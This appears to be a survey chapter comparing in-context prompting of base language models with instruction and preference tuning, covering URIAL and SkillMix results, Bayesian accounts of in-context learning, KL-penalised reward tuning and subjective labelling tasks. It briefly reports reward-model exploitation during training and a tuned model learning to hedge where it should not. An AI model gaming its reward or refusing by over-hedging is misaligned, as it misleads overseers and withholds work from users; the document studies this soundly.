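On tasks with answer keys, extra examples often keep helping well after the point at which assistant behaviour seems to peak, though not indefinitely. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), accuracy also rose and then fell as the prompt grew, dropping sharply beyond 900 examples.

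Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding them at random. Zhao and colleagues tried each of 100 candidates from SkillMix as a fourth example in URIAL and kept the one that gave the highest MT-Bench score. They then searched a shorter list for a fifth and a sixth. Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score rose from 6.95 to 7.61 with one added example and to 7.81 with three. The three together closed about two-thirds of the gap to the tuned model's 8.27. Mistral-7B-v0.2 rose from 7.00 to 7.52 with the first added example, and the next two did not help.

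This search picked the examples by their scores on the test questions, so some of the gain must come from fitting the prompt to those questions. The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge during the search and GPT-4 for the final scores, but the questions were the same. As a check, they ran the prompts on AlpacaEval. Llama's win rate rose from 7.3% to 8.6% with one added example and was 8.2% with three. For Mistral, the first two additions lowered the win rate, and the third brought it slightly above its starting value.

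The search looks even less impressive in their other AlpacaEval results. Llama scored 11.6% with three random SkillMix examples, higher than with any of the searched prompts that also contained URIAL's examples, so the best prompt for one test was evidently not the best for the other.

The prompts found by search also did not transfer reliably to other models. Zhao and colleagues gave Mixtral-8x22B examples that they had selected from another collection for Mistral-7B-v0.2. Its first-turn score went from 8.28 to 8.36 with one added example, fell to 7.79 with two and rose to 8.58 with three. Copying a prompt is free, but a user may have to repeat the search for each new base model.

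URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, and adding more single-exchange examples pushed second-turn scores below those of the bare base model. Zhao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write a follow-up question and answer for each example. Extending URIAL's three examples this way raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three two-turn SkillMix examples to URIAL, with a heading to separate the two groups, raised it to 6.71 and raised Mistral-7B-v0.2's from 5.55 to 6.31. Six such examples did no better than three. The tuned models scored 7.73 and 7.21, so the prompt's original format accounted for a good part of the second-turn gap, but not all of it.

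### The same examples in the prompt and in training

The official tuned models were trained on far more data than any of these prompts contained. To remove that advantage, Zhao and colleagues tuned the two base models on random samples from SkillMix and compared the results with those from prompts containing the same number of SkillMix examples.

With Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting and tuning got almost identical first-turn scores up to about 50 examples, the most the prompt could hold. Tuning kept improving as the training set grew to 4,000. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was ahead from 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt. On the second turn, tuning did better on both models, even though its examples were also single exchanges. Both methods depended on the quality of the examples and did considerably worse with an older collection, Evol-Instruct.

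With only a few examples, prompting did as well as tuning or better, but tuning reached a higher score on Mistral when data was plentiful. The result on Llama is less clear for single questions, because 4,000 examples only brought tuning to about the level of a good prompt, though tuning was clearly ahead in conversation.

Other comparisons show a similar pattern. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* reports that 3 examples in a prompt matched tuning on 5,000, but that with more data tuning kept improving while prompting got worse. *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (2025) compared the two methods on sorting questions into detailed types. When both drew on the same 90,000 tokens of examples, prompting reached 88% accuracy and tuning 83%. Tuning on the full dataset reached 89%.

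OpenAI's claim that some abilities are difficult to reach by prompting is mainly about the highest score, because a developer with a large tuning budget has no reason to stop at 30 examples. The results with few examples are more relevant to whether ordinary assistant behaviour is already latent in the base model, because 30 examples contain much less information than 4,000 but did about as well on single questions with Llama.

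### What a fair comparison needs

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* that earlier studies disagreed partly because they put either fine-tuning or prompting at a disadvantage. Some gave the two methods different numbers of examples or models of different sizes. Others fine-tuned for a single pass over the data and then found that prompting was better. Ghosh and colleagues ask for not only the same data but also the best settings for each method and a measure that means the same thing for both.

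One study compared tuning with few-shot prompting on invented languages, whose strings of symbols follow a fixed grammar, so that no model could have seen the material before. After tuning or prompting, the model had to give valid strings a higher probability than strings with one error. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all 18 models passed 0.99 after tuning on enough examples, such as 512. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the averages for different model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. When both methods had the same number of examples, tuning still scored higher on most models, though prompting came close on a few. On strings from related but altered grammars, the two methods did about equally well. Because the grammars were new to the models, this is evidence about which method teaches better, and it has less bearing on eliciting assistant behaviour that may already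 be latent.

Zhao and colleagues may not have given tuning its best settings in their Llama experiment, which casts some doubt on the result. Tuning on 30 examples meant six passes in batches of eight, or about 24 small adjustments to the weights. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was the same for 30 examples as for 4,000. Ghosh and colleagues found that Llama 3 models typically needed 37 passes to do their best on the invented languages, while Llama 2 models needed seven or eight. The tasks are very different, but it is quite possible that heavier training would have helped Llama-3.1-8B catch up using far fewer than 2,000 examples. On the other hand, light training was evidently enough to change Mistral noticeably. Zhao and colleagues found that tuning it on just three examples changed its predictions throughout a response, whereas URIAL changed them mainly in the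 first few tokens.

The zero-shot results show that decoding settings need the same care for base and tuned models. An evaluator should choose these settings and search for a prompt separately for each model, using questions that are not in the final test.

Compute is harder to equalise, because tuning takes a lot of it once and a long prompt takes a lot on every request. About 50 SkillMix examples fill Mistral's window of 32,000 tokens, so a prompt with 30 of them adds nearly 20,000 tokens to each request. Zhao and colleagues trained on all 4,000 examples for 15 passes, which involves nearly 40 million tokens, and training on a token takes roughly three times as much compute as reading it. On these rough figures, tuning takes about as much compute as 6,000 requests with the long prompt. Software can store the results of reading a fixed prompt and reuse them, which would greatly reduce the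 compute needed for prompting. *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* notes that for a single task, a small set of tuned weights takes up far less storage than a saved prompt, but that storage for tuned weights also adds up if each of a thousand users needs a separate set.

Tuning and prompting can use the same data but different amounts of effort. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, either in training or in its prompt. After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the model almost never picked the right name when given only the description. With the whole dataset in the prompt, it was nearly always right. But tuning did about as well as prompting when the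 researchers had a model generate rephrasings and inferences from the data and added them to the training set, which took more computation but no outside facts. They ran the in-context tests on an instruction-tuned model, so these results concern how a model uses new information, not how well a base model can imitate an assistant.

### Instruction tuning and preference tuning

Zhao and colleagues matched the data only for instruction tuning. Nobody in these experiments gave the prompted model the thousands of human rankings used in preference tuning, and it isn't obvious how they would all fit in a prompt.

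A newer retest suggests that the type of tuning may matter a great deal. In *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025) reused Lin and colleagues' questions and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 3.85 with URIAL and 4.62 in its tuned version, which had both instruction and preference tuning. EuroLLM with 9 billion parameters averaged 4.27 with URIAL and 4.29 in its tuned version, which had instruction tuning alone.

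Ponce and Etchegoyhen think the gaps probably differ because the models were post-trained differently. When they increased the number of examples to 12, the prompted EuroLLM moved slightly ahead of its tuned version, while the prompted Llama still trailed its tuned version by 0.48. If they are right, a good prompt can replace ordinary instruction tuning but not preference tuning. The two families also differ in pretraining data and much else, so the comparison is only suggestive. The tuned Llama's lead was largest on answer depth, where it scored 4.51 against 3.16 for the prompted base model.

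The average scores also did not show some complete failures. Ponce and Etchegoyhen counted responses that never ended or that contained unrequested computer code. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 produced such responses to 13.4% of requests with URIAL, compared with 23.75% with a bare prompt. The rate with URIAL was still too high for a usable assistant, and the tuned version had a lower one.

### Instruction data in base models

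All these comparisons assume that the base model has not already had instruction tuning. That was reasonable for GPT-3 but is less safe now, because many developers add a mid-training stage, in which the model continues to predict text but on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, counts mid-training as part of pretraining, so it still classes a mid-trained model as a base model.

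Mid-training data may include instructions with answers. *OctoThinker* (2025) calls this "an increasingly common practice" and uses a mixture with about 1% of such data. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), adding about 1% of instruction data greatly reduces the instruction tuning a model needs later. In a stage of 100 billion tokens, 1% would be a billion tokens, more than a thousand times as much as Zhou and colleagues used to tune LIMA. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that developers of leading coding models add hundreds of billions of tokens of mid-training, including records of AI agents at work.

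Instruction data can also enter a base model's training set unintentionally. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on the output of other language models. If some of that output came from assistants, the base model has already seen many examples of the behaviour that a prompt is supposed to elicit.

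Instruction data in pretraining tends to make prompting look better than it would on a model trained only on ordinary human text. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scores 6.61 without any examples, so its ability is latent in the sense that it needed no further training. But some of that ability may come from instruction data late in pretraining, in which case the score is weak evidence that predicting ordinary text is enough to produce an assistant. Such data can't explain why prompted models fell behind in Zhao and colleagues' retest, since it would have helped them.

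Researchers can reduce the problem if a developer publishes checkpoints from different points in a model's training, but few developers do. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used checkpoints of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before the later stages, which use more selectively chosen data.

### Access to base models

Researchers usually can't get the base versions of the most capable commercial models. Zhao and colleagues could test GPT-4-Base only because OpenAI gave them access through a programme for researchers. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* had to use davinci-002 as its OpenAI model without reinforcement learning, because it was the last one available in its family.

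Most of the careful comparisons use models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is hard to say how their results would change with scale. In Ponce and Etchegoyhen's tests, moving to smaller models hurt prompting more than tuning, which suggests prompting might catch up in very large models. On MT-Bench, the gap shrank from the small Llama 2 model to the large one but grew slightly in Llama 3, and GPT-4-Base trailed its tuned version by more than any other model in the retest. However, Zhao and colleagues report only the original URIAL prompt for GPT-4-Base. They don't report results with two-turn examples, a search for better examples, or a version tuned on the same data.

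## Why training on examples can do more than showing them

Tuning overtook prompting on Mistral-7B once the training set had thousands of examples, and Ponce and Etchegoyhen's results suggest that preference tuning widens the gap further. Researchers have several explanations for such gaps. More than one may be right, since they concern different parts of the process, but they have different implications for whether a better prompt could close the gap.

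### A prompt as evidence about the text

The documents in a model's pretraining data mostly keep to one subject and form. For example, a Wikipedia biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that a model can predict such documents well only if it infers from the opening what kind of text it has been given, and that few-shot prompting relies on the same ability. When one of their prompts gives GPT-3 "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model assigns the highest probability to "Polish". Few web pages contain lines like these in a row, but each line fits the pattern of a biography.

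They describe this as Bayesian inference, which is a rule for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. The model's prediction is an average over all the kinds of text that the prompt might belong to, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | kind of text, prompt) × p(kind of text | prompt)

Each further example shifts more of the weight to the kind of text that fits all the examples.

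This can happen quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds are 1 to 1,000 that a request without examples comes from a text in which an expert assistant answers questions, and that each worked example is ten times as likely to appear in such a text as in any other. Each example then multiplies the odds by ten.

| Examples in the prompt | Odds of expert-assistant text | Probability |
|---|---|---|
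| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 6 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

A seventh example can add less than a tenth of a percentage point. The examples in this calculation also don't improve the expert-assistant text itself. If the model learned only a mediocre version of that text in pretraining, a hundred examples will make it produce that version very reliably. This would explain why Zhao and colleagues' scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

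The account also fits other results. URIAL's carefully styled answers did much better than plain ones, perhaps because they are stronger evidence of an expert. If each styled answer were a hundred times as likely in expert text as in other text, two would bring the odds to 10 to 1. Pairing answers with the wrong questions lowered scores, which is expected if the model treats the pairs as evidence that the text's answers don't match its questions. The words of a good response are also evidence, which may be why Lin and colleagues found that base and tuned models differ most in the first few tokens.

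To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five "concepts", each with its own rules about which symbols tend to follow which. The networks predicted better when the prompt contained more examples or longer ones. Extra examples made no difference when all the training documents came from a single concept, and in-context learning failed when the prompt came from a concept absent from training. That failure is good evidence that these prompts selected among known patterns and did not teach new ones. But a model trained on much of the web has learned far more patterns than a network trained on five concepts, and may be able to combine them in new ways to handle an unfamiliar one.

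The theory also has trouble explaining some results. Rearranging the same four examples changed the networks' accuracy by 10 to 40%, although a Bayesian who treated the examples as independent evidence would ignore their order. The theory does not explain why larger networks learnt better from examples even when they predicted the training text no better than smaller ones.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested real language models for a property that Bayesian learning requires. If a model predicts an item in a list, generates a few more items itself, and then predicts again, its prediction should not change on average, because it has received no outside information. They found violations, and the models' uncertainty did not fall with more data as it should have. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This rules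 out the exact Bayesian theory, but a prompt could still work mainly by making some kinds of text more likely than others.

### Tuning as a change in the starting odds

If examples in a prompt shift the odds, tuning could change the odds the model starts from. With starting odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of expert-assistant text, a request without examples would be enough. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, found something like this in small models trained on artificial data. They used Bayes' rule to derive a formula for how performance rises with the number of examples, and fitted it to models before and after tuning. Small amounts of tuning greatly changed the estimated starting probability of each task but not the models' knowledge of how to do it. The formula predicted the rest of a learning curve from its start better than three alternatives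 did, but it fitted whole curves no better.

There is also evidence from real language models. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B on the responses from the LIMA examples without the instructions. An automatic judge then compared this model's answers to new requests with those of a copy tuned on the full examples. The model tuned only on responses won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4% of the time against the same copy.

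This training could hardly have taught the model which response belongs to which instruction, so pretraining must have supplied most of that knowledge. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to an instruction's real response and to a response written for a different instruction. The base model gave the real response the higher probability 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model (77.4%). However, it gave other continuations, such as a further question, a higher probability than either response.

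They also tuned the model on narrow sets of examples and tried a method with no training. The judge compared each version with the normally tuned model.

| Change to Llama-2-7B | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Tuned on short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Tuned on school mathematics | 23.7% |
| Tuned on poems | 22.9% |
| Tuned on recipes | 14.6% |
| Tuned on chess games | 2.1% |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4% |

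The model trained only to write poems from their titles gave a reasonable prose answer when asked how US states got their names. The exception was the model trained on chess, which answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all games begin with one of a few moves, which the model learns to produce whatever the request.

The three rules adjusted the base model's probabilities at every word. They made the response more likely to end as it grew longer, penalised repeated words, and raised or lowered the scores of 15 words, including "I" and "We", which the base model often used to begin a mistaken refusal. These simple rules contain no knowledge of test topics such as Broadway actors or kickball, so whatever the model wrote about those topics came from pretraining.

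The results with poems and recipes do not fit the simple version of the inference account, because a poem is not evidence of an expert assistant. Perhaps the model learned something more general, such as that the text after a request carries it out. The narrowly tuned models also had win rates far below 50% against a small model tuned on about a thousand examples. An ordinary training set evidently elicited a good deal more than poems did, and a better one might elicit more still. Instruction data in Llama 2's pretraining could have helped too, but tuning on responses alone worked just as well for OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included such data.

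### Tasks that no prompt can select

If prompts only select among abilities a model gained in pretraining, they should fail on some tasks however well they are written. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) identified these tasks for an ideal Bayesian predictor. If the target is a single task that pretraining covered, some long enough prompt will make the predictor nearly as good as one built for that task. There may be no such prompt if the task needs behaviour unlike anything in pretraining, or if the target is a mixture of tasks, even when pretraining covered each of them.

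They illustrate this with small networks trained on flips of coins with different biases. Suppose the target coin lands heads 20% of the time. An ideal predictor that sees one head in six flips puts the chance of heads at (1 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 25%, and a long enough prompt can bring its estimate as close to 20% as anyone likes.

Now suppose the target is a coin drawn at random from two, one of which lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. The best predictor starts at 50% and moves towards 20% or 80% within a few flips. A prompt of mostly tails would prepare the network for one coin and mislead it about the other, while a balanced prompt would lead it to treat the coin as fair. Changing the weights could produce the right behaviour, but no prompt could, even when the researchers replaced the flips in it with arbitrary numbers chosen by an optimisation program.

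A fixed prefix for a general assistant has to work for a similar mixture of tasks. The analogy is loose, because the request usually shows what sort of answer is wanted. Genewein and colleagues also caution that it is hard to tell which tasks are new to a large model, because its pretraining covers so much.

### Preference tuning as reweighting

Expert answers vary in quality, and preference tuning can favour the better ones. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what it would do if it worked perfectly. The developer tries to maximise

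J(π) = E[r(x)] − β × D(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the tuned model, and r(x) is the reward for a response x. E[r(x)] is the average reward of the tuned model's responses. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over those responses. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the tuned model favours responses that the starting model rarely gives. The constant β sets the price of that departure. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring response every time.

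With the penalty, the best possible tuned model is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tuning multiplies the old probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its reward.

For example, suppose a model's answers to a question are good 5% of the time, fair 60% and poor 35%, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, and that β is 0.5.

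| Answer | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward/0.5) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% | 2 | 54.6 | 2.73 | 36% |
| Fair | 60% | 1 | 7.4 | 4.43 | 59% |
| Poor | 35% | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 5% |

The products add up to Z, which is 7.51, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. Good answers become seven times as common, and poor ones become rare. The model still gives mostly fair answers, because always giving a good one would get a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.5 for moving so far from the original model, for a total of 0.5. Leaving the model unchanged would score 0.7, and the mix in the last column scores about 1.01.

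No other mix does better than π*. A short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows this by rewriting the objective as β log Z − β × D(π, π*), where π is the tuned model. Tuning can't change the first term, which is 1.01 here. The second term lowers the objective unless the tuned model matches π* exactly, in which case it is zero.

Korbak and colleagues point out that this formula is also Bayes' rule, with the starting model's probabilities as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In theory, then, prompting and preference tuning both reweight responses the model could already give, but they use different evidence. Examples in a prompt favour responses that resemble them, while a reward can favour the better of two answers that both sound expert.

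### In what sense this can only elicit

Ideal preference tuning changes how common each response is but adds no new ones, because an answer with zero probability before tuning still has zero probability afterwards, whatever its reward. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) assumes the same limit in its analysis of rewards that are either 0 or 1, which covers only tuned models that never produce what the starting model could not.

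Korbak and colleagues note that one can also draw from the reweighted distribution without tuning, by discarding unwanted samples from the original model. In the example above, a program could keep every good answer, 13.5% of the fair ones and 1.8% of the poor ones. The answers it kept would be 36% good, 59% fair and 5% poor, exactly as after tuning. It would have to generate about seven answers for each one it kept. If preference tuning worked like this, its benefit would be to avoid generating the other six.

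But a probability of exactly zero is very rare, because a language model gives every token some probability, however small. Every possible text therefore has some probability, including proofs that nobody has found. Suppose the model in the example also gives an excellent answer, with a reward of 5, once in a million attempts. After tuning, it would give that answer about 0.3% of the time, or 73% of the time if β were 0.25 instead of 0.5.

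The formula treats this one-in-a-million answer the same way as the sevenfold rise in good answers, so it does not mark where eliciting ends and teaching begins. But it does show how much information the reward has to supply. Picking out one answer in a million takes about 20 bits, compared with about four bits for one in twenty.

### Why real training departs from the ideal

Real training achieves less than the formula implies because it can't reward an answer that never comes up. InstructGPT's developers generated only about eight responses per prompt, so a one-in-a-million answer to any particular prompt would almost certainly not have appeared.

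In one respect, training may achieve more than the formula, which adjusts every response separately, because a network uses the same weights for all its responses. Rewarding the model for checking the arithmetic in one answer may make it check the arithmetic in others, including answers it never produced in training. Sharing weights can also do harm, as when InstructGPT learnt to hedge where it should not have. Korbak and colleagues add that the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution.

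The reward is also only an estimate of what people want, and training can exploit its mistakes. The penalty may matter less than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that it often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. It cites evidence that, for a given distance, the penalty raises the reward model's score without improving the responses by the true standard. A real preference-tuned model may therefore be wherever its developers stopped training, which need not be close to π*.

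Also, the limit applies only to the preference step. Instruction tuning, which came before it in InstructGPT's training, can teach a model to give responses that the base model would almost never produce.

### What comparisons add to demonstrations

A demonstration shows one good response, but not which of the model's habits are bad. Suppose a model usually ends its summaries with an opinion that isn't in the article. Good example summaries omit such opinions, but they also omit countless other things, so they don't single out the opinion as a fault. Ranking the model's opinionated summary below a plain one shows the fault more directly.

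Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested whether learning what to avoid helps. They used datasets in which each item paired a better response with a worse one. In imitation learning, the model trained only on the better response. In preference modelling, it learnt to give each response a score, using the loss

L = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

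The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score equally and 0.13 when the better one scores 2 higher. The researchers then checked how often each kind of model picked the better response in new pairs.

Preference modelling did better than imitation on tasks where quality is a matter of degree. It was far better at judging summaries, and also better at choosing the most sensible continuation of a story and judging which of two situations was more pleasant. The two methods did about equally well on tasks with only two possible verdicts, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether an action is morally acceptable. One reason may be that imitation makes poor use of graded data, because the model must either train on only the very best responses, which are few, or imitate many mediocre ones.

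This suggests that comparisons are most useful for summaries, advice and other work without an answer key. However, the experiment measured how well models judge responses, not write them. The imitation method was also unusually strong on code because its models had already trained on a lot of it.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) finds that making bad responses less likely helps most when the starting model rarely produces the best ones, which is also when imitating the model's usual output would help least. But the probability taken from a bad response does not always go to the good one. When the researchers applied direct preference optimisation to a model with 1.4 billion parameters, both the preferred and the rejected responses became less likely, and the probability went to responses that were not in the comparison data. With a 7-billion-parameter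 model and different data, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

A prompt can also describe faults or include a bad answer labelled as bad. Zhao and colleagues found no clear difference when they removed URIAL's written rules, but those rules were general and did not address the model's particular mistakes.

### More examples than a prompt can use

Training can also use far more examples than a prompt. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) had 9,716 examples for Llama 2, but the prompt could fit only 3,000 tokens of them, so software retrieved the ones closest to each request. Context windows have since grown, but adding examples to a prompt still stops helping after a point. During training, every example that the model predicts badly changes the weights a little, so the four-thousandth example can still correct an error.

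Askell and colleagues did an experiment that bears on whether information simply has more effect in the weights than in the prompt. They wrote a prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and wanted a model that would behave the same way without the prompt.

Training on the conversations directly would have had a different effect, which they illustrate with the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its prompt expects 64 next. A model trained on the list learns to count, but it does not expect a new text to begin with 64. They therefore used a method they call context distillation, which minimises

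D(p₀(X | C), p(X))

Here C is the prompt, X is text from a large collection, p₀ is the original model and p is the model being trained. p learns to give the same probabilities without the prompt as p₀ gives with it.

On many of the tests, the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one. In conversation, contractors preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. So training roughly the same information into the weights had no advantage over putting it in the prompt. If tuning does better than prompting, the likelier reasons are that it uses more data or a different kind of data. The original 14-conversation prompt also did only slightly better than a single-conversation prompt, winning 56% of comparisons with a 13-billion-parameter model and 53% with a 52-billion-parameter one. The inference account predicts that further conversations add little once the model has inferred the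 kind of text from the first.

### Where showing works better than training

For some purposes, a model makes better use of an example in its prompt than of the same example in training. Lampinen and colleagues found this for fictional celebrities, and again in two tests on facts about invented things. In the first, the data included statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The second used syllogisms. The data included the premises that all glon are yomp and that all troff are glon, and the model had to infer that all troff are yomp. The prompt's advantage over tuning was larger for the syllogisms.

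When both premises are in the prompt, the model can use them together as it answers. Training makes each sentence more probable as written, but doesn't necessarily connect it with others. In the celebrity test, the tuned model kept choosing names that had ended training sentences, whatever description it received.

The contrast was weaker when the facts belonged to a larger system. Lampinen and colleagues took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with nonsense, so that dogs became "gruds". The tuned model did better than chance at reversing relations, perhaps because other facts in the data supported the same answers. The prompted model still did moderately better than the tuned one, except on categories with only one fact in the data, where it had almost no advantage.

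All these tests used one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the nonsense words may have hindered it. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt because longer prompts caused interference. So a model may learn more from each example in a prompt than from each example in tuning, but benefit less from large numbers of them. This makes it unlikely that tuning does better because the model learns more from each example.

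### Which explanation fits which result

The explanations make different predictions about experiments in which tuning and prompting gave different results.

| Result | Explanation that predicts it |
|---|---|
| URIAL's three examples brought a base model close to a tuned one | The prompt selects a kind of text |
| Tuned models gave less varied answers and did well even with unrestricted sampling | Reweighting makes poor answers rare |
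| Labellers preferred InstructGPT to a version tuned only on demonstrations 73% of the time | Comparisons identify faults that demonstrations leave alone |
| Mistral kept improving up to 4,000 training examples | Weights can absorb more examples than a prompt can use |
| Tuning on SNLI reached 81%, while examples in the prompt reached 37% | Weights can absorb more examples than a prompt can use |

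Some results fit these explanations less well. If training had an advantage simply because weights can absorb more than a prompt can, training Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 examples should have produced much better results on single questions than its best prompt, but the results were only about equal. Unsuitable training settings may explain this. Raghavendra and colleagues observed a steady rise in mathematical accuracy, which is hard to explain as selection of a kind of text because that selection should be complete after a few examples. Selection also works only if the evidence in a prompt can overcome the model's expectations, and some expectations are very resistant to examples.

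The effects of reweighting and comparisons are hard to separate in the InstructGPT result, because the rewards came from comparisons. An experiment could still show whether reweighting is enough. Researchers could give a base model a good prompt, sample hundreds of responses to each request, and pick the best with the reward model used for tuning. If those responses were as good as the preference-tuned model's, selecting from what the prompted model already writes would account for the whole gain. If they were worse, training probably made the model likely to write responses that were extremely rare before.

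## Tasks on which people disagree about the right answer

On questions of opinion, emotion labeling and personal taste, valid answers differ from person to person, so general skill is not enough to predict what a particular person will say. The examples in a prompt have to change the answer the model would otherwise give, as well as show it what kind of text to continue.

Instruction tuning often makes models worse at using examples in this way, even though it helps with many other tasks. Some other kinds of tuning don't have this effect. The winning entry in a 2025 competition on predicting individual judgements used both tuning and examples.

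### Bringing out a skill and overriding an expectation

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of examples. One is to elicit a capability the model already has, such as translation, where there is little doubt about what counts as a correct answer.

A prompt can also give the model information it could not have learned in pretraining. For example, someone who wants a model to write emails in her own style has to show it some of her emails or describe them in detail. The model then has to move away from its default style. Sorensen and colleagues call the ability to do this in-context steerability.

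A model can infer a rater's standard from a few examples only if its initial expectations are not too strong. Suppose every rater is either strict or lenient about what counts as sarcasm, and a strict rater is three times as likely as a lenient one to give each rating in the prompt. If prompting works roughly like inference, a model that starts with a 50% probability that the rater is strict will reach 96% after three examples, while a model that starts at 1% will reach only 21%. Both models may be equally good at recognising sarcasm, so a low score on such a task does not show that a model lacks the underlying skill.

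### Emotion labels in 2024

Some of the first evidence that examples in the prompt have little effect on tasks where people disagree came from emotion recognition. In *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) asked six models, including GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, which emotions annotators had found in tweets and Reddit comments. A post could have several labels or none. The prompt contained 25 labelled posts, chosen for their similarity to the post the model had to label.

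All six models did clearly worse than Demux, a much smaller model built in other work by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model. On the Reddit comments, Demux's scores were more than 50% higher.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the labels in the prompt with random ones, so that the answers would mostly reflect what the model had already learned. Correct labels rarely worked much better than random ones, and for GPT-3.5 they made almost no difference. Even with correct labels, the larger models' answers were closer to their answers with random labels than to the annotators' labels.

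GPT-3.5 could follow examples whose labels matched what it already tended to predict. When researchers used the model's own labels in the prompt examples and scored its answers against more of its own labels, its score nearly doubled.

Adding expert-written explanations of the labels to the examples did not help much either. In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (2024), Chochlakis, Maruthu Pandiyan and colleagues tested this on newer models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini, using 100 posts about emotions and 100 about moral judgements. The explanations greatly helped the smallest model with emotions but hardly helped the larger ones. Experts who checked a sample of the larger models' own reasoning found at least 90% of it relevant and plausible. The models often missed sarcasm, but their readings of the posts were generally defensible, though different from the annotators'.

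Prompting may trail the best systems partly because of the labels. Emotion datasets usually combine several annotators' labels into one, and the combined labels may not match how any one person reads the texts, which would make them hard to learn from examples. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (2024) reports that this accounts for some of the gap, but not all, and recommends predicting individuals' labels instead.

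These studies also do not show whether post-training made the models resistant to examples. Chochlakis and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the large models and could not control for how much preference tuning each had received. Their larger models were all post-trained, while two of the three smallest, Gemma and OLMo, were base models. The larger Llama 2 chat model resisted examples more than the smaller one, so size probably had some effect of its own. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and later experiments on related tasks give a better idea of what post-training does.

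### Base models against their tuned versions

Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions on Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many of the tasks involve predicting one person's survey answers, ratings or preferences from that person's earlier ones. Others use interchangeable texts, such as poems in a particular form, or random draws from an unknown distribution.

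The researchers tested Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Each prompt described the task and gave examples from a single person or source, within a limit of 1,024 tokens. For each tuned model, they tried the base model's prompt format and two chat formats, and reported the best result. They then ran the same experiment on eight datasets of general ability, most of which have an answer key.

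| Effect of instruction tuning on accuracy | Fell significantly | No significant change | Rose significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum Suite (76 comparisons) | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| General ability (24 comparisons) | 2 | 13 | 8 |

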